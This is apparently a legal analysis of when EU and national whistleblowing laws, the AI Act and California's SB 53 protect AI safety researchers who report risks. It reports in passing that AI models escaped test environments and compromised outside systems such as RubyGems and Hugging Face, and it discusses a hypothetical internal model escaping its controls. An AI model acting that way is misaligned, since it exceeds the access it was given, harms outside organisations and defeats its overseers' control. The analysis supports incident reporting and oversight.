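National rules on press freedom may separately protect a source, and Article 15(2) leaves those rules in place. A whistleblower who wants to rely on them needs advice on her country's law before she contacts a journalist.

### How well national laws protect whistleblowers

Government Accountability Project, working with the Whistleblowing International Network, scored each member state on 20 standards. A state received one point for substantial compliance with a standard, half a point for partial compliance and none for non-compliance. The assessment covers the law as of 31 December 2025. At least one other expert checked each score.

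The average was 14.2 out of 20. Cyprus and Romania came top with 18, and Germany, where several AI developers have offices, came last with 10. Most states prohibit a wide range of retaliation. They do much worse on what happens after an employer breaks the ban:

- Fourteen states scored zero on the burden of proof.
- More than half do not clearly guarantee that a whistleblower gets her job or professional position back.
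- Compliance on interim relief, such as pay while a case continues, was only 55.6%.

These scores mainly measure how laws are written, rather than how often whistleblowers win. All 20 standards count equally, so a state loses as much for failing to publicise its law as for having a useless rule on the burden of proof. Germany's rank partly reflects its rules on the burden of proof, which the Federal Labour Court may have improved by reading "justified grounds" strictly.

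*How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (Rebegea and Terracol, 2026), a report for Transparency International and its partners with contributions from 19 national experts, examines how the laws work in practice. It found that reinstatement is rare and that compensation is often slow, capped or hard to get, as Nowers summarises it. Many laws copy the Directive's wording on the burden of proof without ensuring that the burden shifts to the employer. Many authorities lack the power to prevent retaliation or impose meaningful penalties. Transparency International's *Whistleblowing Authorities in Europe* adds that no country's institutions yet perform all the functions that whistleblowing laws need, from advice to enforcement.

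Many of the same national experts worked on both assessments, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. The finding on remedies is still plausible, and VoiceGuard's interviews support it. A slow remedy could be especially harmful to a safety researcher. Few companies train the most capable models, and two years away from that work could leave her skills out of date even if she recovered all her lost pay.

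### When reporting risks is the job

The worst result in Government Accountability Project's assessment was for "duty speech", meaning disclosures made as part of ordinary work. Compliance was 14.8%, equivalent to full marks in only four of the 27 states. The researchers used this sub-indicator to find patterns and did not count it separately towards a country's score. In most states, people who disclose a problem in the course of their duties are protected only if they use the prescribed channels.

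Safety researchers look for problems in models and tell their colleagues about them as part of their job. Suppose a researcher writes in her monthly evaluation report to the head of testing that the biological tests do not meet the AI Act's requirements, and he removes her from the project. Under many national laws, her warning does not count as a report because she did not use the internal reporting channel, so she cannot rely on the presumption of retaliation.

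Government Accountability Project attributes such gaps to loopholes that are not in the Directive, which is only partly convincing. Article 5 defines internal reporting broadly, as communicating information on breaches within an organisation, and would cover her evaluation. But Article 6 requires her to report "in accordance with Article 7", which refers to internal reporting channels and procedures. A court could read the two articles together as protecting her or as leaving her unprotected.

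Employers have a fair argument for limiting which critical evaluations count as protected reports. If all of them did, nearly any decision about a safety researcher's pay or duties could lead to a presumption of retaliation. But the limit leaves the least protection to the people the company pays to notice problems. A developer could reduce this harm by treating a written warning of a suspected breach as a report when the author marks it as one, whichever manager receives it.

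Bypassing a manager is not always safe either. An internal auditor at a hospital company owned by the city of Munich was dismissed after reporting alleged shortcomings in the management of its housing directly to the supervisory board. German labour courts upheld the dismissal, and in January 2026 the European Court of Human Rights declared his complaint inadmissible. That court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, so its decision does not settle what the Directive protects. But a developer that wants its researchers to be able to warn the board should formally include the board or one of its committees in the internal channel.

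Until national laws improve, the researcher can protect herself by sending the same finding through the official channel, with a copy of her evaluation and a sentence on which rule she thinks the company has broken. This turns a routine disagreement into a formal accusation, which she may not want. But if she waits until her manager has decided to remove her, the report may come too late to protect her.

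## When an AI risk concern counts as a breach of EU law

A researcher has to know which rules the EU Whistleblowing Directive covers before she can say which one her company has broken. Article 2 sets out the areas of law covered, and Article 5 defines a breach and the kinds of information about one that a person can report.

### The definition of a breach

Article 2(1) covers breaches of the EU laws listed in the Directive's annex. These deal with public procurement, financial services, product safety, transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, food and animal welfare, public health, consumer protection, and privacy and network security. The article also covers breaches that harm the EU's finances and breaches relating to the internal market, such as cartels and illegal state aid.

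A report that a model could help someone build a biological weapon falls under the Directive only if one of the laws it covers regulates that danger, because the Directive does not list dangerous technology as a separate area.

Under Article 5(1), an act or omission is a breach if it is unlawful under the EU rules the Directive covers or if it defeats their object or purpose. The second part covers abusive practices. Recital 42, which refers to the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, describes these as conduct that does not appear unlawful in formal terms but defeats the purpose of the law. In a leading case, *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company exported starch products to Switzerland, collected EU export refunds and had the goods brought straight back. It had met the formal conditions, but the Court held that it could lose the refunds if it had created those conditions artificially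 to get the money.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Suppose a developer divided one training run between two subsidiaries on paper so that neither appeared to pass the threshold. An engineer who reported this would have a good claim to be reporting a breach, even if each subsidiary's paperwork was correct.

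A dangerous release probably falls under this part of the definition only if the company has got around a rule that applied to the model. A researcher might argue that any dangerous release defeats the AI Act's purpose, because the Act aims at a high level of protection for health and safety. A court would probably not accept that argument, because Article 5 refers to the purpose of "the rules".

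Article 5(2) lets people report breaches that have not happened yet if they are "very likely to occur". Only the breach has to be very likely, so people can report it even if the harm it might cause is unlikely, as many of the worst outcomes from AI are. For example, a researcher could report that a company is almost certain to release a model without a legally required test, even if the chance that someone uses the model to build a biological weapon is one in a thousand.

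Under recital 43 of the EU Whistleblowing Directive, people who raise reasonable concerns or suspicions deserve protection even without positive evidence, as do people who report attempts to conceal a breach. The recital excludes unsubstantiated rumours, hearsay and information that is already fully public. An employee who only points out that a published safety report omits a test may therefore have no protection, but one who knows from internal messages why the test is missing should have it.

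### AI and the Directive before August 2026

Until August 2026, a report about AI usually had to fit one of the older areas in the annex:

- **Product safety:** a toy maker sells a talking doll whose chatbot tells children how to light fires.
- **Consumer protection:** a developer advertises that outside experts tested its model when nobody did.
- **Data protection:** a company trains a model on customers' private messages without a legal basis.
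- **Network security:** a cloud provider hides a break-in that it had to notify to the authorities.

These routes are still open, even though the annex names some laws that the EU has since replaced, including the 2001 directive on general product safety and the 2016 directive on network security. Under recital 19, references to the old laws carry over to the new ones.

None of the four fits the safety researcher's worry about biological weapons. Her report doesn't involve personal data or a break-in, the company may not have advertised anything about the tests, and it is doubtful whether an online chatbot is a "product" under the general safety rules.

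### Article 87 and the argument about earlier protection

Article 87 of the AI Act closed much of this gap in August 2026. It applies the Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them, according to the text reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 87*.

If AIWI is right that the AI Act is a product safety law, Article 87 changed less than it seems to. The Commission disagreed. According to eucrim, it stated that the Directive's protection would "not automatically apply" to reports of AI Act infringements before 2 August 2026. The word "automatically" leaves room to protect a report that also concerned, for example, an unsafe toy, so the dispute is over reports that concern only the AI Act.

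AIWI's reading has some merit. In an interview for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the AI Act as "product legislation" built around ideas such as placing something on the market. In a 2026 text of the amendments to the act, the Council of the European Union notes that the act applies together with the EU's existing product laws for some high-risk systems.

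The wording of the annex supports the opposite reading. It covers laws on "manufactured products" that are listed in the annexes to another regulation, on market surveillance, and the AI Act did not amend those lists to include the Act. Article 87 would also have been largely unnecessary if the Directive had covered the whole AI Act from the start. The Commission's view therefore seems stronger for general-purpose models, which are not manufactured in the ordinary sense. AIWI's view is more convincing for AI built into machines, toys or medical devices, where older product laws applied regardless of the AI Act.

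The AI Act rests largely on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, but that probably isn't enough to bring it under the directive's reference to the "internal market". Most of the laws in the annex rest on the same power, and the EU would have had little reason to list them individually if those words already covered them all.

The argument still matters to anyone who suffered retaliation for a report made before 2 August 2026. It could also matter in a country whose whistleblower statute does not yet reflect Article 87.

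### Whether the lists name the AI Act

The Directive's annex did not list the AI Act in the EU's consolidated text of 30 December 2024, six months after the act was adopted. The regulations on crowdfunding, crypto-assets and digital markets each amended the annex to include themselves, but the AI Act relies on its own Article 87. This makes no practical difference for the Directive itself.

A national statute that protects reports of any breach of law needs no change, but one that copies the directive's annex needs an amendment to cover the AI Act clearly. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, some member states may be late in applying the new protection.

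In such a country, it is unclear whether a researcher could rely on Article 87 against a private employer. The article is part of a directly binding regulation, but it refers to a directive, and the Court of Justice has long held that a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private employer. A judge would have to read the national statute in line with EU law as far as its wording allows. The researcher could argue that Article 87 fills any remaining gap, but that argument is untested.

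Someone reporting an AI risk should check whether their country's whistleblowing statute covers the AI Act, either by name or through a general clause. If it does not, the report should also mention any product safety, consumer or data protection rule that the same facts might break.

### How Article 55 turns risks into duties

Article 55 is the part of the AI Act that matters most to a safety researcher, since most of the Act does not concern catastrophic risk. It gives providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk four duties, and an insider could notice a failure in any of them.

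| Duty under Article 55 | Something an insider might report |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave | The biological test uses questions that much weaker models already answer |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Staff found a way around the safeguards months ago and nobody has tried to fix it |
| Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay | A model damaged another company's systems and managers decided to tell no one |
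| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | Contractors can copy the model's weights without approval |

If the model has systemic risk, the safety researcher in the earlier example may be wrong that no law required better biological tests. Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art, though it does not prescribe a particular biological test. A test well below that standard could be a breach. If the model does not have systemic risk, Article 55 does not apply and she is probably right.

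The AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported, but it defines them by their results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty to report may therefore not apply when a model breaks into an outside system but does little damage.

In May 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had filed no formal incident report. The article presents this as a failure to follow the rules but adds that the law is not entirely clear on how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. In July, OpenAI's models escaped another test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform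 that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report that incident but might not have to report future ones.

An engineer who knows of a similar escape does not have to settle whether it met the AI Act's reporting threshold before she reports it. If lawyers and journalists who follow the Act cannot agree on that threshold, her belief that the company should have filed a report is probably reasonable.

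### Departures from the Code of Practice or a safety framework

Departing from the voluntary Code of Practice does not by itself break the law. Under Article 55(2), a provider that does not rely on the Code must show by other adequate means that it meets its duties. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, similarly writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects them to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters in another way.

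Departing from the Code is evidence of a breach, and the strength of that evidence depends on which commitment the company dropped. According to Soares, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed under the Code to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. Those commitments follow Article 55 closely, so a signatory that ignored them would need a good explanation. Failing to follow the Code's measure on a healthy risk culture would be much weaker evidence, because Article 55 does not mention culture.

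The same reasoning applies to a provider's own safety framework, which sets out the tests it will run and the risks it will not accept. Signatories of the Code must write and implement one. A signatory that breaks its framework probably departs from the Code as well, and the AI Office can ask how it now meets Article 55. For a company that never signed, the framework is closer to an internal policy. Breaking it may still be useful evidence, because the company did less than it had itself decided safety required.

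Breaking a promise can itself breach consumer law. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which is listed in the annex to the Whistleblowing Directive, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a firm, verifiable commitment in a code of conduct that it has told them it follows. The broken promise must also be likely to affect what an average consumer decides to buy. A developer that advertised its chatbot to the public by saying it follows the Code could breach this rule if it broke such a commitment, but one that sells only to businesses would not.

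A whistleblower who reports only that a company did not follow its own framework is describing a broken promise. To report a suspected breach of EU law, the whistleblower should explicitly link that failure to a legal duty, for example by writing, "The company did not follow its framework, so I believe it has not assessed this risk as Article 55 of the AI Act requires."

### What the Omnibus postponed

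The amendments known as the AI Omnibus changed which AI Act reports the Directive protects for now. They took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028 (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026). The stand-alone systems include those used in education, biometrics and migration (Axios, *Europe's AI Act gets real*, 2026).

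Someone who reports today that an exam-grading system lacks the human oversight the AI Act will require is not reporting a current infringement. In November 2027, if the company plans to keep selling the system unchanged, they might argue that a breach is very likely. That argument would be much harder to make a year earlier, because the company would still have time to fix the system. Other laws, such as data protection law, may cover the same facts in the meantime.

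The Omnibus did not postpone Article 55. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, and these bans have been in force since 2 December 2026.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents (*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission can also fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover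 or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Citing that report, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) says that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. By November, the Commission was asking the two companies how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

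The public record up to late November consists mostly of questions. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as evaluation results. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. Until regulators can check such claims themselves, an insider may be the only person able to tell them that a provider's answer is false.

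### Case 1: falsified evaluation results

Suppose the AI Office asks a provider for its biological test results. An engineer sees that the document going to the Office gives a success rate of 4%, while the logs show 40%.

This is the easiest of the four cases. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The engineer does not have to show that the model is dangerous, or even that the tests were bad. If the difference turns out to have an innocent explanation, such as two versions of the test, she is still protected as long as her suspicion was reasonable.

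Selective reporting, which is more common than fabrication in most fields, would probably also count as a breach. A company that ran the test ten times and sent only the most reassuring result has given an incomplete answer, even if that result is genuine.

The case for a breach is a little weaker if the company sent the document voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did at first, because the rule on false answers covers formal requests. But Article 55 requires providers to document their adversarial testing, and false documentation is unlikely to satisfy that requirement. If the engineer suspects that the real results would reveal a breach, she could also describe the document as an attempt to conceal it.

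### Case 2: a promised evaluation skipped before release

A provider has signed the Code and committed in its safety framework to an outside test of biological capabilities before every major release. It is due to launch a major release on Friday, but nobody has booked the laboratory for the test.

The missing test is strong evidence of a breach, but not proof. Article 55 requires adequate evaluation rather than this particular test, so the company might answer that an internal test covered the same ground. The researcher should therefore check what replaced the outside test, if she can do so safely. If nothing did, the company has no current evidence about a risk it considered serious enough to test for. Old results would not help it much, because a new model may be far more capable than its predecessor.

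Because the launch date is fixed and the test has not been booked, a release without the test is very likely, and she can report it before it happens.

Her case is weaker if the promise appeared only in a blog post by a company that has not signed the Code. The provider would still have to meet Article 55 if its model has systemic risk, but the promise would be weaker evidence of what the law requires. If the model is below the systemic-risk threshold, she may have to rely on consumer law alone.

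### Case 3: a release despite unmitigated risk

This time the company has run good tests. They show that users can bypass the model's safeguards and get useful help with a biological weapon. Managers plan to release the model anyway.

Article 55 requires the provider to mitigate systemic risks, not eliminate them, and sets no numerical limit on the risk that may remain. Whether the company has breached the article therefore depends largely on how the managers reached their decision. If they did nothing about the results, the company has not mitigated the risk, and the researcher can report a likely breach with some confidence. The researcher can also do so if the company releases the model even though the remaining risk exceeds the limit in its own framework.

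It is harder to tell whether a concern counts as a breach when experts disagree. Suppose managers add a filter, conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable and write down their reasons, but a researcher thinks the filter is useless. She may be right about the danger, but a regulator might decide that the company's judgement was defensible, in which case there was no breach.

The researcher can still qualify for protection if she had reasonable grounds to think the mitigation fell short of Article 55. She needs specifics to show this. A court can assess a report that the filter failed in 30 out of 50 attempts and that the framework allows no more than one failure, whereas saying the model "is not ready" mostly shows that she disagrees. No court appears to have ruled on what separates reasonable grounds from disagreement, and both she and the company have reason to put their reasoning in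 writing.

### Case 4: a dangerous model used only inside the company

A developer decides that its newest model is too dangerous to sell. It keeps the model in-house, where hundreds of copies write code and run experiments with little supervision. A researcher thinks the model could escape its controls.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on models before they reach the market or enter service. Constantin reports that lawyers have used this exemption to argue that the act does not cover tests. The question became urgent after the summer's incidents, in which models still under test caused trouble outside the company. Google has reported a similar case, in which a Gemini model accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

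The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 of the AI Act partly supports this, because it names the development of a model as a possible source of systemic risk, alongside its sale and use. Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses of other models, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Gori finds no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

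A company can hardly call its internal use of a model testing once hundreds of copies are writing its production code. The AI Act treats supplying an AI system for the provider's own use in the EU as putting it into service, which would strengthen the case that EU law applies if some of that work took place in Paris or Dublin. The link to EU law is much weaker if all the work takes place in California and the company never offers the model in Europe.

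To be protected, the researcher has to show only that she had reasonable grounds to think the act applies, whereas the AI Office may have to persuade a court that it does apply before it can use its powers. A public statement by the Commission that the duties start with pre-training is a good ground. Even if a court later adopted the narrow reading, a report she made before the judgment should still be protected.

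An employee still has to identify a failure under Article 55 of the AI Act, such as poor security around the model's weights or no assessment of how the model might escape. If the company has carefully done what Article 55 requires and her only objection is that no one should build such a model, she is not reporting a breach.

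## Risk concerns that break no law

An AI developer can obey every law and still alarm the people who test its models. Consider three cases:

- A developer's safety framework lets it release a model that no more than doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous biological task. Careful tests show an increase of 1.7 times, and managers approve the release. A researcher thinks the limit should be 1.2.
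- A company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the amount at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Its staff find that the model gives unusually good advice on growing dangerous viruses.
- A developer has promised on its website to give outside experts four weeks to test every major model. It deletes the promise in May and releases a new model in June after adequate tests of its own. An engineer thinks outsiders would have found more.

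Suppose that in each case an employee raises the problem through the internal channel and then loses her job.

### The three cases under the Directive

The Directive protects her only if she had reasonable grounds to believe that she was reporting a breach. A danger alone is not enough.

The researcher who dislikes the limit could argue that a company which tolerates a doubling is failing to mitigate the risk, which Article 55 of the AI Act requires it to do. Her argument would be stronger if other developers used much lower limits. If she only prefers a limit of 1.2 to a limit of 2, she disagrees with her employer but has no breach to report.

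Staff working on a small model may still have a breach to report, because computation is not the AI Act's only test for systemic risk. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model also has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and its provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. Staff who reasonably believe that their model has reached that level can report a failure to notify. But if the model is excellent at virology and mediocre at everything else, the company probably had nothing to notify. The Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, but the duties in Article 55 apply only after it does so.

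The engineer has the weakest case, because a company can't break a promise it has already withdrawn. Consumer law might help her if the company's advertising in June still mentioned outside tests.

Oddly, the rule on reasonable mistakes can give more protection to an employee who understands the law less well. Suppose two engineers report the same lawful release and give equally good warnings about its danger. The Directive protects the engineer who reasonably but wrongly thinks the AI Act forbids the release, but not the one who has read the Act closely and knows that it doesn't.

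### ISO's definition of wrongdoing

All three reports do fit the definition of wrongdoing in clause 3.8 of ISO 37002, which is "action(s) or omission(s) that can cause harm". The harm can lie in the future, and the clause's examples include conduct that creates a risk of harm to public health and safety or to the public interest. The examples also include breaches of a company's own policies, but that example doesn't cover the engineer's report, because her employer changed its policy before acting.

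Taken literally, the definition covers almost every release of a capable model, because any such model can harm someone. Under the guideline, a whistleblower should still have a reasonable belief that her information is true, one that another person in her position would share. That requirement applies to her belief that the model scored 1.7, but a handler would have to decide during triage and investigation whether that score is too high.

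Clause 4.3 of ISO 37002 covers how a company determines the scope of its whistleblowing system, so an AI developer could also adopt the guideline but exclude disagreements over risk limits. That would be a poor choice, because it would remove the main thing the guideline adds to the Directive. Even with the widest scope, the guideline doesn't give a dismissed employee a claim in court, which requires a statute.

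### National laws with a wider scope

Article 2(2) of the Directive allows member states to protect reports in areas the Directive does not cover. Some have used this freedom, or kept older laws, to protect warnings about dangers that break no law.

**Ireland** has the clearest wording for a safety researcher. The Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), the current text of the Irish statute, counts it as a wrongdoing if someone's health or safety has been, is being or is "likely to be endangered". This ground is separate from breaches of law. The worker need only reasonably believe that her information tends to show the danger, and a court must presume that her disclosure is protected until someone proves otherwise.

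The word "likely" could still exclude warnings about improbable catastrophes. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a breach of legal obligations, Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal read the same word in a similar British statute as requiring more than a possibility. Irish courts don't have to follow that ruling. A researcher could also argue that the danger has to be likely, not the injury. Releasing a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping a terrorist arguably endangers people on the day of release, just as flying a badly maintained aircraft endangers its passengers even if it lands safely.

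The Irish act also excludes matters that the worker is employed to detect, unless they involve an act or omission by the employer. A safety researcher's job is to find dangerous capabilities, so she should report the decision to release the model, which is the employer's act, and use her test results as evidence.

**France** protects reports about "une menace ou un préjudice pour l'intérêt général" (a threat or harm to the general interest). The Journal officiel's *LOI n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (2022) includes these in its definition, alongside crimes and breaches of French or EU law. Before 2022 the threat had to be serious. The new law dropped that condition, according to a circular from Ucanss, which represents France's social security funds as employers.

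Internal reports in France must concern facts that have occurred or are very likely to occur. A researcher should therefore base her report on the existing test result and the scheduled release rather than on a bioweapon attack, which may be very unlikely. She must also act in good faith and receive no direct payment for the report.

The Directive lets people go straight to the press about an imminent or manifest danger only if the danger comes from a breach. French law refers instead to such a danger to the general interest, giving a risk of irreversible damage as an example, and its definition of a whistleblower already covers people who report threats. A researcher in Paris could therefore claim protection for publicly opposing the lawful release of a dangerous model's weights. She would lose that protection if her disclosure harmed national defence or security, so she should leave out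 anything that would help someone build a weapon.

**The Netherlands** protects reports of a *misstand*, roughly an abuse. Staatsblad's *Wet van 25 januari 2022* (2023), the Dutch implementing act, includes in this term conduct that puts the public interest at stake by endangering public health or people's safety. The public interest is at stake if the conduct affects more than personal interests and is serious, extensive or part of a pattern.

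The Dutch sentence ends with a phrase about an "improper" way of acting, but it is unclear how much of the sentence the phrase qualifies. If it covers every danger on the list, the researcher has to show that managers behaved improperly, which is hard when they followed their own framework. The government's brochure at wetbeschermingklokkenluiders.nl (2023) puts dangers to health, safety and the environment on a separate line from dangers to the proper running of a public service or company. That layout supports a narrower reading of the phrase, which would help the researcher, but the brochure does not bind a court.

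**Sweden** uses a more open test. The act published in Svensk författningssamling (2021), the official statute series, applies to reports of misconduct when disclosure is in the public interest, and a separate paragraph covers breaches of EU law. Guidance from IVO (2022), the Swedish health and social care inspectorate, adds that there is normally a public interest when the misconduct is serious and affects people who can count as the public. A possible pandemic easily passes that test, but it is unclear whether a careful, lawful decision by managers qualifies as misconduct.

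Germany went beyond the Directive in a different way. Its whistleblower act covers all criminal offences, lesser offences punishable by a fine if the rule broken protects life, health or workers' rights, and breaches in a long list of other legal areas, nearly all of which are violations of law. A researcher could argue that a reckless release might lead to negligent homicide, which is a crime, but the act covers future violations only if they are very likely.

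The table shows the probable result if each employee reports internally. No court appears to have decided a similar case, so the entries for national laws are based on the wording of the statutes.

| Rules | The limit is too lax | The small model is dangerous | The company dropped its promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Directive alone | Protected only if she reasonably believes Article 55 requires a lower limit | Protected only if she reasonably believes the company had to notify the Commission | Protected only if she reasonably suspects another breach, such as misleading advertising |
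| Ireland | Probably protected | Probably protected | Protected if she reasonably believes the release endangers someone |
| France | Probably protected | Probably protected | Protected if she can point to a threat, rather than just the lost promise |
| Netherlands | Probably protected if managers need not have acted improperly | Probably protected on the same condition | Uncertain, because the link to a danger is weaker |
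| Sweden | Uncertain | Probably protected if managers ignored the finding | Uncertain |
| Germany | Much as under the Directive | Much as under the Directive | Much as under the Directive |
| ISO 37002 | The company should assess the report, but she has no legal protection | Same | Same |

### The same report in Dublin, Paris and Berlin

Suppose a US developer employs one safety researcher in each of the three cities, through companies large enough to need an internal reporting channel. All three report on the same day that the limit of 2 is too lax, but none thinks the company has broken a law.

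In Dublin, the handler must treat the report as one about a danger to health or safety, acknowledge it, follow up and give feedback. If the company dismisses the researcher, it must rebut the presumption that her disclosure qualifies for protection. If she took the same concern to an Irish authority, she would also need to reasonably believe that her information is substantially true and that the matter is within that authority's remit.

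In Paris, the company must also process the report, and any retaliation is void. Once the researcher presents facts suggesting that she made a protected report, the employer must prove that its decision was duly justified. The court can order the employer to advance money for her legal costs.

In Berlin, the handler must check whether the report falls within the act's scope and may close it if it doesn't. The researcher cannot rely on the act's presumption of retaliation, but ordinary employment law still gives her some protection. Once she has been in the job for six months, a German employer above a minimum size needs a valid reason to dismiss her, and a polite internal warning is rarely a valid reason. She would have less protection against less visible penalties, such as losing her place on the next evaluation, and very little protection in her first six months.

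The developer might therefore owe a full response to two of the three people who sent it the same report. A single policy that applies the Irish or French scope everywhere would be easier to run, and the handler in Berlin would not have to tell a researcher that the channel does not cover a possible catastrophe.

### Halet v Luxembourg

A researcher in Berlin may also have an argument under human rights law. In *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights protected a man who had revealed lawful conduct.

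Raphaël Halet was one of the two PwC employees whom Luxembourg prosecuted over the LuxLeaks affair. He had given a journalist 16 documents, including 14 tax returns of multinational companies. The tax arrangements were legal. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000, and in 2021 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found, by five votes to two, that this did not violate his freedom of expression. In February 2023 the Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation, found by twelve votes to five that it did.

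The Court weighs six factors, which it first set out in *Guja v Moldova* (2008):

- whether the whistleblower had other effective channels;
- whether the information was authentic;
- whether the whistleblower acted in good faith;
- how much the public interest gained from the disclosure;
- how much harm the disclosure caused;
- how severe the penalty was.

In *Halet*, the Grand Chamber explained that information can be in the public interest if it concerns unlawful acts, acts that are legal but reprehensible, or a matter that provokes a serious public debate. The public interest is strongest in the first category and weakest in the last. The Court also accepted that such information can concern private companies, although it usually concerns public bodies.

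The Court's reasoning on channels fits the three AI cases closely. Helping clients reduce their taxes was PwC's normal, lawful business, so the Court saw little point in asking Halet to complain to his managers about it first. A researcher who objects to her company's official risk limit is in much the same position, because her complaint would go to the people who chose the limit.

Her case is weaker on the harm disclosure could cause. Halet revealed tax returns, whereas a biological test log might reveal how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A disclosure that gave the score but left out the method would stand a much better chance. Dismissal would count in her favour, because it is a heavier penalty than Halet's €1,000 fine.

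*Halet* is still a weak substitute for a statute. The European Convention on Human Rights binds states rather than companies, so an employee would normally have to lose in the national courts, which can take years, before she could complain that they had failed to protect her speech. The balance is also hard to predict, since two levels of the European Court of Human Rights disagreed about the same 16 documents. *Halet* is most useful as an argument in the national courts, which should take its six factors into account when they judge a dismissal.

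A separate EU law, the Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, could help an employee if the company sues her for revealing confidential test results. It exempts disclosures of "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" made to protect the general public interest, and "misconduct" and "wrongdoing" seem to cover more than illegal acts. The exemption does not protect her from dismissal.

### California's SB 53

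California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets out a danger test specifically for AI. It forbids developers of the largest models from retaliating against certain employees who report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but doesn't have to identify a breach of law. These employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself.

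The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

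Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal process for anonymous reports. They must update the whistleblower monthly on the investigation and the company's response, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out any who are accused in the report. The Directive does not require an anonymous channel or reports to the board, and it allows three months before the first feedback.

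The researcher who thinks the limit is too lax would have a strong case under SB 53 if she could connect the 1.7 figure to a real chance of mass casualties, but merely preferring a lower limit would not be enough there either. The engineer could rely on the danger ground, or report a violation if the abandoned promise was part of the company's published safety framework. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so dropping the commitment without publishing the change would break the law.

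SB 53 would not protect staff working on the small model, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, twenty times as many as theirs. The California law does not require a breach, but its computation threshold is higher than the EU's.

SB 53 also limits its protection to employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes a data engineer who happens to find a bad result, and probably freelance testers. For safety researchers, though, it is nearly the reverse of the European problem with duty speech, because SB 53 was written for people whose job is to find risks, and it protects reports to a manager. Outside the company, it protects reports to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but not to the press or the EU's AI Office.

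### Should the Directive cover lawful dangers?

The first argument for a wider scope is that it would be clearer to both reporters and recipients. In its submission to the Commission, NEIWA reported that people often cannot tell whether a concern falls within the Directive, and that this uncertainty can delay or prevent reports. A biologist at an AI company can judge whether a model is dangerous far better than she can interpret Article 51 of the AI Act. NEIWA also said that some organisations have ignored reports of possible corruption because the Directive does not explicitly list it.

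The other main reason to accept these reports is early warning. Legislators usually write safety rules after they have understood a danger, and staff at AI developers may see it years earlier. A fixed limit, such as 10^25 operations, will also miss a growing number of dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computation.

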